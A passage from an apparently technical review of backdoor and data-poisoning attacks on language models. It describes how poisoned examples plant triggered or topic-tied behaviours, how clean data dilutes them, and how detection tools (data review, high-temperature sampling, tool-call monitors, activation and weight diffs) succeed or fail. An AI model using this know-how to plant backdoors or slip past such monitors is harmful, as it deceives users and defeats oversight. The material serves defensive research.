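| GTA (tool use) | 58.5 | 48.2 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 46.6 |
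| BBQ (social bias) | 87.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |

The 4B model and its clean control both lost about seven points on average, so the poison can't be the cause. The 8B model lost almost nothing, which fits the earlier finding that larger models forget less during fine-tuning. The smaller model might have kept more of its skills if the mixture had included general examples. A change in answer format is unlikely to explain the 4B model's fall on ARC-Easy, because another language model judged those answers by their meaning.

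Some benchmark scores differed sizeably between the poisoned models and their controls, which the averages don't show. The poisoned 4B model scored 6 points lower on MMLU and 11 points lower on HellaSwag, but 19 points higher on LiveCodeBench. The poisoned 8B model scored about 8 points lower on BBQ. Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one control per size, so they can't tell how much of these differences is ordinary variation between runs. The poisoned models also trained on twice as many examples and for 398 updates rather than 200, which could change their skills even if the extra examples were harmless.

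The poisoned models improved on the task they trained for. In untriggered conversations, the 4B model chose the tool call that the user wanted 57% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards, and the 8B model went from 60% to 89%. The clean controls reached about 88%. Detection tests have to examine something other than usefulness, because the poisoned agent does the job better than the original.

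### Stratified inoculation prompting

Some developers want to create a narrow trigger so that an unwanted behaviour stays confined to it. Suppose a dataset of French answers is useful, but nearly all of them are in capital letters, so removing the faulty examples would remove most of the French. With inoculation prompting, mentioned earlier as a remedy for emergent misalignment, every training example would carry an instruction to use capitals, which in effect acts as a trigger. The developer then leaves the instruction out in use, hoping that the model will still answer in French but without the capitals.

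The trigger is often too broad. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on three datasets and found that it prevented misalignment on ordinary questions. But prompts that resembled the inoculation instruction in form still triggered misalignment, even when they were harmless or meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, generally reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

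Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trace the fault to a lack of contrast. If every example carries the same instruction, no example shows what the model should do without it. Their remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, uses a small set of examples that are free of the undesired trait. These clean examples receive varied prompts that don't ask for the trait: neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite, and instructions not to follow the inoculation instruction. The remaining examples keep the instruction. In the main experiments, the researchers had 250 clean examples for a training run of about 5,000, and repeated each about five times so that they filled a quarter of the run.

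They tested this on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in six setups, each pairing a desired trait with an undesired one. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100 for how strongly, not how often, each trait appears. "Leakage" is the score for the undesired trait under six kinds of prompt that don't request it, including prompts that closely resemble the inoculation instruction. They measured the desired trait under a standard assistant prompt.

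| Desired trait / undesired trait | Leakage, standard | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, clean data only | Desired trait, standard | Desired trait, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| French / capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
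| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Stratified prompting reduced leakage in all six setups, from 53 to 22 on average. Some of the remaining leakage was present before fine-tuning. The model in the flattery setup, for example, already scored 28 for flattery under the standard prompt. Stratified prompting fell short most clearly in the financial setup, where leakage stayed far above the level for a model trained only on clean data and the desired trait became weaker. The desired trait scored higher in the other five setups, although two of those gains, for self-introduction and historical context, could be due to chance.

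These models trained on about three contaminated examples for every clean one, which would break the rule that N should not exceed B. In the tool-calling sweep, no model with 795 clean examples kept its behaviour conditional. The type of trigger may explain the difference. An inoculation prompt describes the behaviour in plain words, so a chat model can connect the two before training begins, which it cannot do with an arbitrary trigger. The number of contrast examples needed probably depends on how natural the link is between the trigger and the behaviour.

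### Which clean examples narrow the trigger

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. In the first three rows below, the training examples are the same and only the prompts attached to the clean ones differ.

| Treatment of the clean examples | Mean leakage, six setups | Leakage, capitals only |
|---|---|---|
| Same inoculation instruction as the rest | 53 | 31 |
| One neutral prompt | 43 | 29 |
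| Varied prompts | 35 | 10 |
| Varied prompts, each example repeated about five times | 22 | 5 |

For the capitals, a single neutral prompt hardly reduced leakage, but varied prompts cut it by two thirds. In the poetry setup, the single neutral prompt raised leakage from 20 to 30. Evidently, showing a model ordinary behaviour in one context doesn't teach it to behave that way everywhere else. Repetition reduced leakage further, but leakage rose slightly when the repeated examples filled half of the training run instead of a quarter.

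The prompts closest to the trigger seem to have done the most to limit leakage. Leaving out the prompts that told the model not to follow the inoculation instruction raised average leakage by 2.0 points, and leaving out those that asked for the opposite raised it by 1.5. Leaving out the neutral or unrelated prompts raised it by about half a point or less, which could be chance. All these effects are small, partly because the remaining kinds of prompt replaced those left out, but they are what one would expect if the model learns the trigger's boundary from contrast with similar prompts.

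The resulting trigger can be very narrow. The French model scored 91 for capitals under the exact inoculation instruction, but only 14 when other prompts asked for capitals in different words. In an earlier online post of the same title, Dymkiewicz and colleagues report that training on clean answers to rephrasings of the instruction sharply reduced the undesired trait under new rephrasings, but the exact instruction still produced it as strongly as before. Near-miss tests would therefore detect little of the trait in such a model, even if the testers had guessed the trigger's meaning and missed only its wording.

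Clean examples with the trigger have a different effect, because they directly contradict the contaminated ones. When the researchers replaced up to half of the contaminated answers under the inoculation instruction with clean ones, the undesired trait weakened roughly in proportion under that instruction, while leakage under other prompts changed little. The proportional drop is close to the result of the n/(n + m) calculation for prompts that a model can't tell apart.

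The other traits in the clean examples also matter. In a separate test on the French setup, clean examples made up 10% of the training data. When these were French answers without capitals, the model scored 69 for French under the standard prompt. With ordinary English answers to similar questions, it avoided capitals about equally well, but its French score was 2, the same as before fine-tuning. The model had learned to associate both French and capitals with the inoculation instruction. French answers to mathematics problems gave a score of 64, so clean examples could come from another subject as long as they showed the trait the developer wanted to keep.

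Narrowing the trigger also reduced emergent misalignment, measured on general questions under the standard prompt. Compared with standard inoculation, it lowered the share of coherent answers that were harmful from 28.5% to 12.6% in the financial setup, from 11.0% to 2.1% in the sports setup, and from 29.3% to 10.6% in the medical setup. The financial figure is the least certain, because little more than a third of that model's answers were coherent enough to count.

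A developer who can identify the clean examples could instead train on them alone. Repeating the 250 clean examples for an equally long run produced less leakage than stratified prompting, but it preserved less of the desired trait. In the financial setup, it also left 287 of 600 answers too garbled to score. Stratified prompting is therefore most useful when the contaminated examples contain something worth keeping.

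The method depends on the clean set containing no examples of the undesired trait. When about a dozen of its 250 examples showed the trait, average leakage rose from 22 to 30, although those examples filled only 60 of roughly 5,000 places in the training run. When half of the 250 showed it, leakage reached 59, higher than with standard inoculation. Leaving clean examples among the contaminated ones did not increase leakage, even at a rate of 50%. Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced these errors at random, whereas a real filter would tend to miss the subtle cases. They haven't tested how much leakage those cases would cause.

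## Behaviours tied to a topic or task instead of a trigger word

Suppose a model answers in German whenever someone asks about volcanoes. The topic acts as the trigger, so people will set off the behaviour without knowing a code word. This changes the effect clean data can have, because a topic people ask about may well appear in Alpaca with normal answers, whereas an invented code word never does.

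Adding an English answer to a question about volcanoes, an English answer to one about earthquakes (a contrast example), or a thank-you letter (a general example) lowers the poison share by the same amount. Only the volcano answer contradicts the poisoned examples, because it shows the model a different response to the same kind of question.

Topics also have less clear boundaries than code words. It is easy to check whether a question contains a code word, but a question about Pompeii might or might not count as one about volcanoes. The false-trigger rate therefore depends partly on which questions the tester counts as on-topic.

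### The first experiments, in 2023

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attack, though its trigger is a fixed phrase, such as a politician's name, that users might type without knowing about the poison. The researchers poisoned data from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, so that the phrase made the model give negative judgements or useless output. As few as 100 poisoned examples had this effect, and it carried over to tasks outside the training set.

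In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used no trigger. Their method, AutoPoison, pairs ordinary instructions with answers that another model wrote while following a hidden extra instruction. They wanted the trained model to follow the hidden instruction everywhere.

Yan and colleagues combined the two ideas in an attack called Virtual Prompt Injection, which aims to make the model respond to one topic as if the user had added an instruction, for example to be negative about it. The 520 poisoned examples in their main experiments, 1% of Alpaca, were all about the topic. For comparison, they tested AutoPoison at the same 1%, using instructions drawn at random from Alpaca. The table shows how often each 7B model produced the targeted behaviour on the topic.

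| Topic | Targeted behaviour | No poison | AutoPoison | Virtual Prompt Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Negative answer | 0% | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | Negative answer | 6% | 34.5% | 72% |
| Abortion | Negative answer | 10% | 22% | 32% |
| Python programming | A harmless fixed line in the code | 0% | 0% | 39.6% |

The two attacks used the same number and share of poisoned examples, so the difference comes from what those examples were about. Only seven of the random Alpaca instructions mention Biden.

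The 44.5% rate is about as high as this attack could reach, because the model that wrote the poisoned answers was negative about Biden only 44% of the time even with the instruction in its prompt. Some test questions are about plain facts or his achievements, which leaves little room for criticism. A model can therefore have fully learned the behaviour even when its ASR is well below 100%.

Yan and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned examples from 26 to 1,040. With 26 examples, 26% of the model's answers about Biden were negative, and the effect stopped growing at about 520. The model needed more examples to learn to insert the line of code, and the first effect appeared at about 260. The number and share of poisoned examples rose together in these runs.

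The poisoning had little effect on other topics. The share of negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. The largest change on any neighbouring topic was for DeepMind, from 6.2% to 11.5%, in the model poisoned against OpenAI. That could be chance, because the researchers tested 27 neighbouring topics with about 200 questions each. The model poisoned on Python inserted the line in 3% of its Java answers. Ratings of answers to general instructions hardly changed.

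Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared topic triggers with specific trigger tokens, including at higher poison shares than earlier studies typically used. Topic triggers were generally better at making a model negative about something, but making it positive was difficult with either kind. One possible reason is that the unpoisoned model could already be positive, as it was in 82.5% of its answers about Biden in the Alpaca results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trigger type, however, because the topic and token attacks also used different methods.

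### PoisonForge

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, tied the behaviour to a kind of task. They took 50 examples from each of 20 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions and added 10 poisoned examples from another task. They then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on such mixtures. Poisoned examples made up 1% of the examples and, in a typical mixture, 1.8% of the tokens. Each model trained for six passes, for a total of 60 exposures to poisoned examples.

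The target tasks were writing a poem from a title, a story from a list of facts, and a story from a short summary of an event. The poisoned model was meant to mention something unrelated in these tasks, such as a particular country. The ASR is the share of answers to the target task that mention it. The researchers varied four properties of the poisoned examples. The table gives average results for the poem task.

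| Dimension | Options | Mean ASR | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of content | Year, location, animal, person's name | 78%, 59%, 51%, 13% | Any member of a category, five mentions |
| Mode | One fixed term, any member of a category | 58%, 50% | Five mentions |
| Mentions in each poisoned answer | One, five | 26%, 58% | One fixed term |
| Length of answer | 100, 500, 1,000 words | 34%, 26%, 11% | One fixed term, one mention |

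Answers had a target length of 500 words in every row except the last. At that length, with 10 poisoned examples, 11 of the 12 models had an ASR above 70% in their most vulnerable configuration. The exception, Mistral-7B, reached 57%. These are the highest results from 16 configurations per model. The average over all configurations was much lower, at 39%, and lower still for stories from event summaries (22%) and stories from facts (12%). Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable.

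Ten poisoned examples can teach a model either a general rule or a few specific words. In the category mode for years, the examples contained only seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their answers did not appear in the poisoned data. With names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. Names are a much larger and more varied category, which probably made the rule harder to infer.

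Longer answers seem to dilute the poison within each example, since one mention makes up less of the text. In a follow-up on Qwen-2-7B, changing only where the mention appeared in the poisoned answers changed the ASR three- to fourfold at 1,000 words, so the difficulty of writing a long answer can't be the whole explanation. These experiments kept the number of poisoned examples at 10, which shows that equal counts don't imply equal training signal.

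ASR also depended on which tokens counted toward the training loss. The main experiments counted only answer tokens. When the researchers also counted instruction tokens, the average ASR for three models fell from 39% to 18%. Much of the loss then came from predicting instructions, which contained no poisoned content.

Updating all the weights gave an average attack success rate of 5%, compared with 43% for LoRA. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the poisoning signal being diluted across more parameters. However, they used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which could explain the difference instead.

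Three of the same researchers later found evidence for this second explanation. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) updated all the weights of 72 poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models at different learning rates. Sixteen reached an ASR of at least 60%, all at the higher rate. Full fine-tuning at a low learning rate may therefore have protected the models in *PoisonForge*, but full fine-tuning alone doesn't prevent the attack.

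### Other poison budgets

*PoisonForge* includes one small test that increases the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20. The ASR of Qwen-2-7B on the fact-based story task rose in seven of eight configurations and fell in the other, from 20% to 9%. The largest rise was from 5% to 29%.

*Localize-and-Detect* covers a wider range, with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones. It reports how many models repeated some word or phrase that was absent from the original model's answers in at least 60% of their own answers to the target task. With 10 poisoned examples, 15 of 36 models did so, compared with 24 with 30 examples and 25 with 50. The paper doesn't break the ASR down by number of poisoned examples, but this measure follows the ASR closely, so most of the gain in ASR probably came between 10 and 30 examples.

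Both tests kept the clean data fixed, so the poison share again rose with the number of poisoned examples, from 1% to 2% in the first test and to 4.8% in the second.

### Leakage to other tasks

On tasks the attack didn't target, the planted content appeared in an average of 0.47% of the *PoisonForge* models' answers. Three models had higher averages, between 0.74% and 1.38%, and the highest rate for any single configuration was 6.6%. Poisoning also had little effect on general skill. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average, and 16 of the 36 scores went up.

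An average over many tasks can hide a large leak in one of them. The researchers tested 10 prompts from each of 50 tasks, so a model that mentioned the content in 60% of its answers to one task, and never in the others, would average only 1.2%. *Localize-and-Detect* shows this problem in its results, which include 90 answers on each of 140 other open-ended tasks from 108 poisoned Llama models.

| Target task | Median ASR | Median of the average rates on other tasks | Models at 60% or more on some other task |
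|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 78% | 2.7% | 16 of 36 |
| Turn of dialogue | 65% | 0.3% | 1 of 36 |
| Story from facts | 17% | 1.1% | 6 of 36 |

The averages are again low, but 23 of the 108 models showed the planted content in most of their answers to at least one other task. The original model rarely mentioned this content on these tasks, so the poison must be responsible. The behaviour that spreads is exactly what the poisoned examples taught, unlike in emergent misalignment.

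In 23 of the 36 story models, the planted content was more common on some other task than on the target task. Two of them mentioned a planted name in about 80% of stories written from event summaries, but in only about 20% of stories written from facts, the task that the poisoned examples used. Their training mixtures had no normal story-from-summary answers to discourage this. Contrast examples from neighbouring tasks might reduce such leakage, as they did for false triggers in tool-using agents, but *Localize-and-Detect* doesn't test them.

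The behaviour also depends partly on wording. Each task in these experiments has a standard instruction that appears in both the poisoned examples and the test prompts. When the researchers rewrote the instructions so that they shared no four-word sequence with the originals, the median ASR fell from 59% to 47%. Most of the effect remained, so the models had learned something about the task itself. But the standard instruction worked to some extent like a trigger phrase. A test that reuses it will therefore overstate the effect on users who phrase the request in their own words.

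### Clean examples on the same topic

None of the 20 ordinary tasks in *PoisonForge* was a target task, so no clean example showed a normal response to the target instruction. The results therefore can't show how well the attack would work against a dataset that already contains many such responses, such as ordinary poems.

*Localize-and-Detect* tests whether the choice of clean data matters when that data also leaves out the target tasks. The researchers trained 12 Llama models with each of four clean datasets, using the same 30 poisoned examples each time. Nine models reached an ASR of at least 60% with 20 clean tasks, eight with 40 tasks, eight with 100, and seven with 1,000 examples of general chat. If each task still supplied 50 examples, as the description suggests, going from 20 to 100 tasks cut the poison share from 2.9% to 0.6%. As with a trigger word, adding unrelated material barely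 weakened the behaviour.

Yan and colleagues found a much larger effect from clean data on the same topic when they tested it on Alpaca. They kept the poisoned examples at 0.5% of the set, or about 260, and varied the number of normal answers on the same topic from roughly zero to 520. The "if proportional" columns give the result expected if the behaviour weakened in proportion to the poisoned share of the examples on that topic.

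| Normal answers on the topic | Poisoned share of the topic | Negative about Biden | If proportional | Line inserted in Python code | If proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44.5% | 44.5% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 130 | 67% | 29.0% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 19.5% |
| 260 | 50% | 21.5% | 22.3% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| 390 | 40% | 14.5% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 11.7% |
| 520 | 33% | 13.0% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 9.8% |

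The behaviour fell by 71% for Biden and by 96% for Python between the rows. These drops could not have been predicted from the number of poisoned examples or their share of the whole dataset, because both hardly changed.

The Biden results stay close to the proportional prediction, as the n/(n + m) calculation implies for examples that a model can't tell apart. The Python results match it at first but then fall well below it. With 520 normal answers, the line appeared in only two of 164 test programs, compared with a predicted 16. As with the tool-calling agents, a behaviour may disappear abruptly once it becomes the less likely option. The test has only two topics and one set of training runs, so it is uncertain which pattern is more typical.

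### The same 50 answers in two datasets

Returning to the volcano example, suppose two training sets each contain 10,000 examples, including the same 50 volcano questions with German answers. Nothing else in the first set mentions volcanoes, while the second also has 450 volcano questions with normal English answers.

| | No other mention of volcanoes | 450 normal answers about volcanoes |
|---|---|---|
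| Poison count | 50 | 50 |
| Poison share of the whole set | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Poisoned share of the volcano examples | 100% | 10% |
| German answers about volcanoes, if the model fits the data perfectly | Nearly all | 10% |

Both sets would look the same in a paper that reported only the count and share of poisoned examples.

The evidence for the first set is fairly good. *PoisonForge* and *Localize-and-Detect* both show that 10 to 50 examples can teach a behaviour on a task the clean data doesn't cover, although many configurations failed. The second set has nine normal answers for each poisoned one, while Yan and colleagues tested no more than two. If the Biden pattern continued to that ratio, the behaviour would fall to about a tenth of its original rate. If the Python pattern is more typical, the behaviour would disappear well before the ratio reached nine to one.

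The 450 normal answers would protect less against the backdoor if the model could distinguish them from the 50 poisoned examples. For example, if the poisoned examples all asked for poems and the clean ones all asked for facts, the model could fit both by answering in German only when asked for a poem about volcanoes. The number of clean examples on the topic is therefore only a rough guide to protection, because they also need to cover the same kinds of request as the poisoned ones.

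A topic, like the code word that also occurs in ordinary questions, appears in clean data, so a larger dataset should protect common topics more than rare ones. Alpaca has seven examples that mention Biden and 131 on Python programming. If 50 poisoned examples were added on each topic, they would make up 88% of the Biden examples but only 28% of the Python ones. In a dataset of a million examples with the same mix of topics, those shares would fall to 27% and 2%. Diluting the poisoned examples with ordinary data might therefore work for topics that people often ask about.

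None of the studies discussed here tests this directly. A direct test would keep the poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data in which the topic occurs at its natural rate. A second series of runs would add the same amount of clean data with every mention of the topic removed. If the behaviour weakened only in the first series, the cause would be the normal answers on the topic rather than the size of the dataset.

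Even if the protection is real, a developer can't easily provide it on purpose. Yan and colleagues note that it is simple to add clean examples for popular programming languages, but hard to cover every controversial subject that someone might target. The rarest topics in a dataset are therefore probably the easiest to poison, and a developer is also least likely to have clean examples for them.

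## What dilution does to detection

Adding clean examples barely weakens most triggered backdoors, but it can make them harder to find. A reviewer who samples the training data finds poisoned examples less often, and a tester sees fewer false triggers when the clean data includes contrast examples. General data can also weaken the traces that narrow training leaves inside a model. Dilution doesn't hide a backdoor from a monitor that checks an agent's actions, because the agent still has to carry out the harmful action.

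### Reading a sample of the training data

Suppose a reviewer reads k examples drawn at random from a set with poison share p. Each is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned example is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table applies this to 250 poisoned examples. The last column assumes that the reviewer recognises only one in five of the poisoned examples in the sample, so p becomes p/5.

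| Total examples | Poison share | Chance that 1,000 examples include poison | Examples to read for a 95% chance | Chance of recognising any in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | nearly 100% | 120 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 92% | 1,200 | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 22% | 12,000 | 5% |

When the poisoned share p is small, a reviewer has to read about 3/p randomly chosen examples for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the amount of reading grows in proportion to the dataset, while the attack usually gets only slightly harder, if at all.

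Reading more examples helps only if the reviewer can recognise the poison. A German answer to an English question is obvious. A poem that mentions a country, as in *PoisonForge*, looks ordinary on its own, and a reviewer might become suspicious only after seeing several. The number lists that taught Clarke and colleagues' model to answer in German contain nothing a reader could recognise, so even reading the whole dataset wouldn't help.

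A program can screen every example, but dilution increases the share of flagged examples that are false alarms. Suppose a dataset contains 250 poisoned examples, and a filter flags 90% of them and 1% of the clean ones. The filter flags 225 poisoned examples at any dataset size, along with about 1,000 clean examples in a set of 100,000 and 10,000 in a set of one million. The share of flagged examples that are poisoned falls from 18% to 2%.

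### Testing with ordinary prompts

People who download a model rarely have its training data, but they can test how it behaves. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), 59 of 75 backdoored models never showed the targeted behaviour on 1,000 prompts without the trigger, and none showed it on more than five, so ordinary prompts may reveal little. The few times the behaviour appeared were concentrated on the same prompts across models, mostly requests to transform a given input, such as classifying the emotion of a sentence. The choice of test prompts may therefore matter as much as their number.

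Clean training data makes such tests less informative. The tool-calling agents trained on few contrast examples misbehaved on almost every request, which any tester would notice, but with 3,181 contrast examples the typical rate was only 0.3%. At that rate, the formula used for data review gives a 95% chance that 1,000 similar requests would produce at least one unwanted call, but someone would have to inspect the calls to find it.

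Standard alignment benchmarks didn't identify these agents. Pallakonda and colleagues compared them with cleanly trained controls on four tests of truthfulness, social bias and excessive refusal. The poisoned 8B model scored 55.6 on TruthfulQA and its control scored 55.3, while the original model scored 67.0, so the drop came from fine-tuning rather than the poison. The poisoned model did slightly better than its control on XSTest. The only sizeable gap was the 8B model's lower BBQ score, mentioned earlier. Benchmarks measure average behaviour on prompts without the trigger, and a backdoor that is well confined to its trigger barely affects that behaviour.

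### Sampling at high temperature

A tester can make rare behaviour more common by raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. If one continuation is r times as probable as another at temperature 1, the ratio at temperature T is

r^(1/T).

If a continuation is one ten-thousandth as likely as the most probable one at temperature 1, it is one hundredth as likely at temperature 2. Pallakonda and colleagues sampled their agents on 1,000 untriggered requests, with up to ten random seeds, and counted how often the unwanted call appeared. They also tested two variants of each agent after further reinforcement learning. The table gives the variant with the lower rates.

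| Model | Most probable output | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, poisoned | 0.3% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 4B, poisoned, then reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 8B, poisoned | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 8B, poisoned, then reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Clean controls, 4B and 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A threshold of 0.5% at temperature 2.0 flagged all six poisoned models and neither control. The two controls produced no such call in 12,000 samples, but two models are too few to estimate reliably how often the method would wrongly flag other clean models.

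The method needs the model's weights and a way to recognise the unwanted call. The researchers searched for a text string they had planted, which a real tester wouldn't know. They suggest using a general classifier of dangerous calls instead, but haven't tested this. Their best open monitor, described below, wrongly flags 1.73% of legitimate calls at normal settings. This is close to the 2–4% signal in the table, so a tester using the monitor would probably need a clean model for comparison.

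All six models were trained on data in which half the examples were poisoned, so the effect of dilution on this test is unknown. Reinforcement learning tied the behaviour more closely to its trigger and weakened the signal somewhat. More contrast examples might have a similar effect.

### Monitoring tool calls

A monitor can also check each tool call before it runs, which requires no access to the model. Pallakonda and colleagues tested such a system on 3,181 malicious and 6,826 legitimate calls. A classifier with 66 million parameters first labels each call as safe, suspicious or critical. A larger language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies each critical call.

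| Monitor | Malicious calls detected | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The smallest judge overruled the classifier on two malicious calls because the user was asking about a related subject. All 3,181 malicious calls were the same command in different conversations, so the perfect detection rates show that changing the context didn't affect detection, but not that the monitor would recognise other harmful commands. The false alarm rates are better evidence because they come from thousands of different legitimate commands. At a rate of 1.73%, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would cause about 17 false alarms.

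Pallakonda and colleagues didn't vary the poison share for this test either, but the share should hardly matter here because the monitor checks the tool call, which is the same however the model learned to make it. The approach doesn't work for backdoors that only change text, such as a biased answer about a politician, because there is no tool call to check.

A monitor with access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, could cover some of those cases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple classifiers used activations to detect that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, so they almost always ranked misbehaviour above normal behaviour. The paper cautions that this may not hold for other model families or for backdoors designed to evade such classifiers.

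### How general data fades the traces of narrow training

Activations can also reveal what a model was trained on when nothing in the prompt is related to it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measures this by running a model on 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, the researchers computed

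δ_j = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

at a middle layer. They then translated δ_j into the words it most resembles, and also added it to the model's activations to see how its answers changed. Either method tended to bring up the fine-tuning topic.

To test whether this was useful, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning. It identified the broad topic for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no information about activations did so for 39%. One of the models had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The word "cat" was near the top of the word list for that model, although someone reading the dataset would have found nothing about cats.

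The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cake baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. They tested this by replacing the activation's component along δ_j with its value from before fine-tuning. Loss rose on the fine-tuning data, so the model had been using this constant signal. On ordinary web text, loss fell for two of the three models tested, which suggests that the signal had been making their predictions worse there.

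Mixing in general data should therefore weaken the signal, and an experiment confirmed that it does. The experiment added up to 80,000 passages of web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts.

| Fine-tuning documents to web text | Share of fine-tuning documents | Effect on the traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.1 | 91% | Much weaker in general, at the baseline for Llama 3.2 1B |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | The agent's average grade no longer exceeded the one for naming the broad topic |
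| 1 to 2 | 33% | Steering results near the baseline for all three models |

The traces faded more gradually in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma3 1B than in Llama, and some relevant words remained in Qwen even at the highest dilution. Llama also learned the false facts less well once web text was present, while the drop in the other two models was much smaller. Some of the fading in Llama may therefore reflect weaker learning rather than better concealment.

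### Backdoors in the weights

These 33 models had no triggered backdoors. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, applied the same activation method to five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared it with methods based on outputs and weights. Two of the models were trained on data built from Alpaca instructions, with poisoned examples making up 50% of the data for one and 20% for the other.

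Their weight method subtracts the original model's weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and splits the difference into separate directions:

ΔW = Σ σ_i × u_i × v_iᵀ.

Here v_i is a pattern of internal activity, u_i is what the matrix adds to the model's internal state when that pattern occurs, and σ_i is the strength of that change. Translating the u_i with the largest σ_i into words can reveal the backdoor behaviour. The best version of this method placed a relevant word among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. On the ordinary versions of the backdoors, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as any other method.

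Two differences could explain why this result seems to conflict with the mixing experiment, in which traces had largely disappeared at a share of 33%. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each method by the rank of a word they already knew to look for, whereas the GPT-5 agent had to guess the topic, a harder test that a faint trace is more likely to fail. The behaviours also differed, and a single repeated phrase or subject is easier to recognise than a set of false facts.

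Another weakness of the activation and output methods is that they work only if the backdoor leaves a trace on text without the trigger. In versions of the models where it left almost no trace, both methods largely failed, while the best weight method was mostly unaffected. Other changes to the models hid the backdoor from the weight methods but not from the other two. A defender who has both models should therefore use more than one kind of comparison.

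The same study shows why clean controls matter. One method looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour and often ranked it first or second. It ranked the trigger just as high in a control model that had seen the trigger only with normal answers, so it had found an unusual feature of the training prompts rather than evidence of a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also compares backdoored models with honestly trained ones. In 11 of its 23 designs, the trigger and several similar phrases each appeared in 12.5% of training prompts, with the similar phrases paired with honest answers. On 12 models whose backdoors were harder to read, the improved method ranked the trigger's tokens first in all 12, while the simpler method did so in eight.

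Pallakonda and colleagues tried a cruder comparison, measuring how far fine-tuning had shifted the distribution of weights from the original model. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and recorded its highest value in any weight matrix. That value was 0.0067 for the poisoned 4B model and 0.0030 for its clean control, and 0.0410 and 0.0280 for the corresponding 8B models. The difference between poisoned and clean models remained when they compared them after equal numbers of training steps.

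No fixed cut-off would work for both sizes, because the clean 8B model had shifted more than the poisoned 4B model. An auditor therefore needs a clean control trained in the same way as the suspect. The researchers trained theirs on the clean half of the suspect's own data, which an outside auditor would rarely have. With only one control per size, they could not estimate the test's error rate. They also tested only a poison share of 50%, and a small number of poisoned examples in a large clean set would presumably cause a much smaller difference.

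### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's files but no training data, clean model for comparison or further training. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates continuations under 510 different sampling settings. It then collects text fragments that recur in the output as possible triggers.

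The scanner tests each fragment for three signs of a trigger: the model's attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the fragment are low, the output becomes more predictable, and the normal answer becomes less likely. The scanner then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether any of them substantially changes the answers.

| Models tested | Flagged as backdoored |
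|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed reply | 36 of 41 |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 5 of 6 |
| No backdoor | 0 of 13 |

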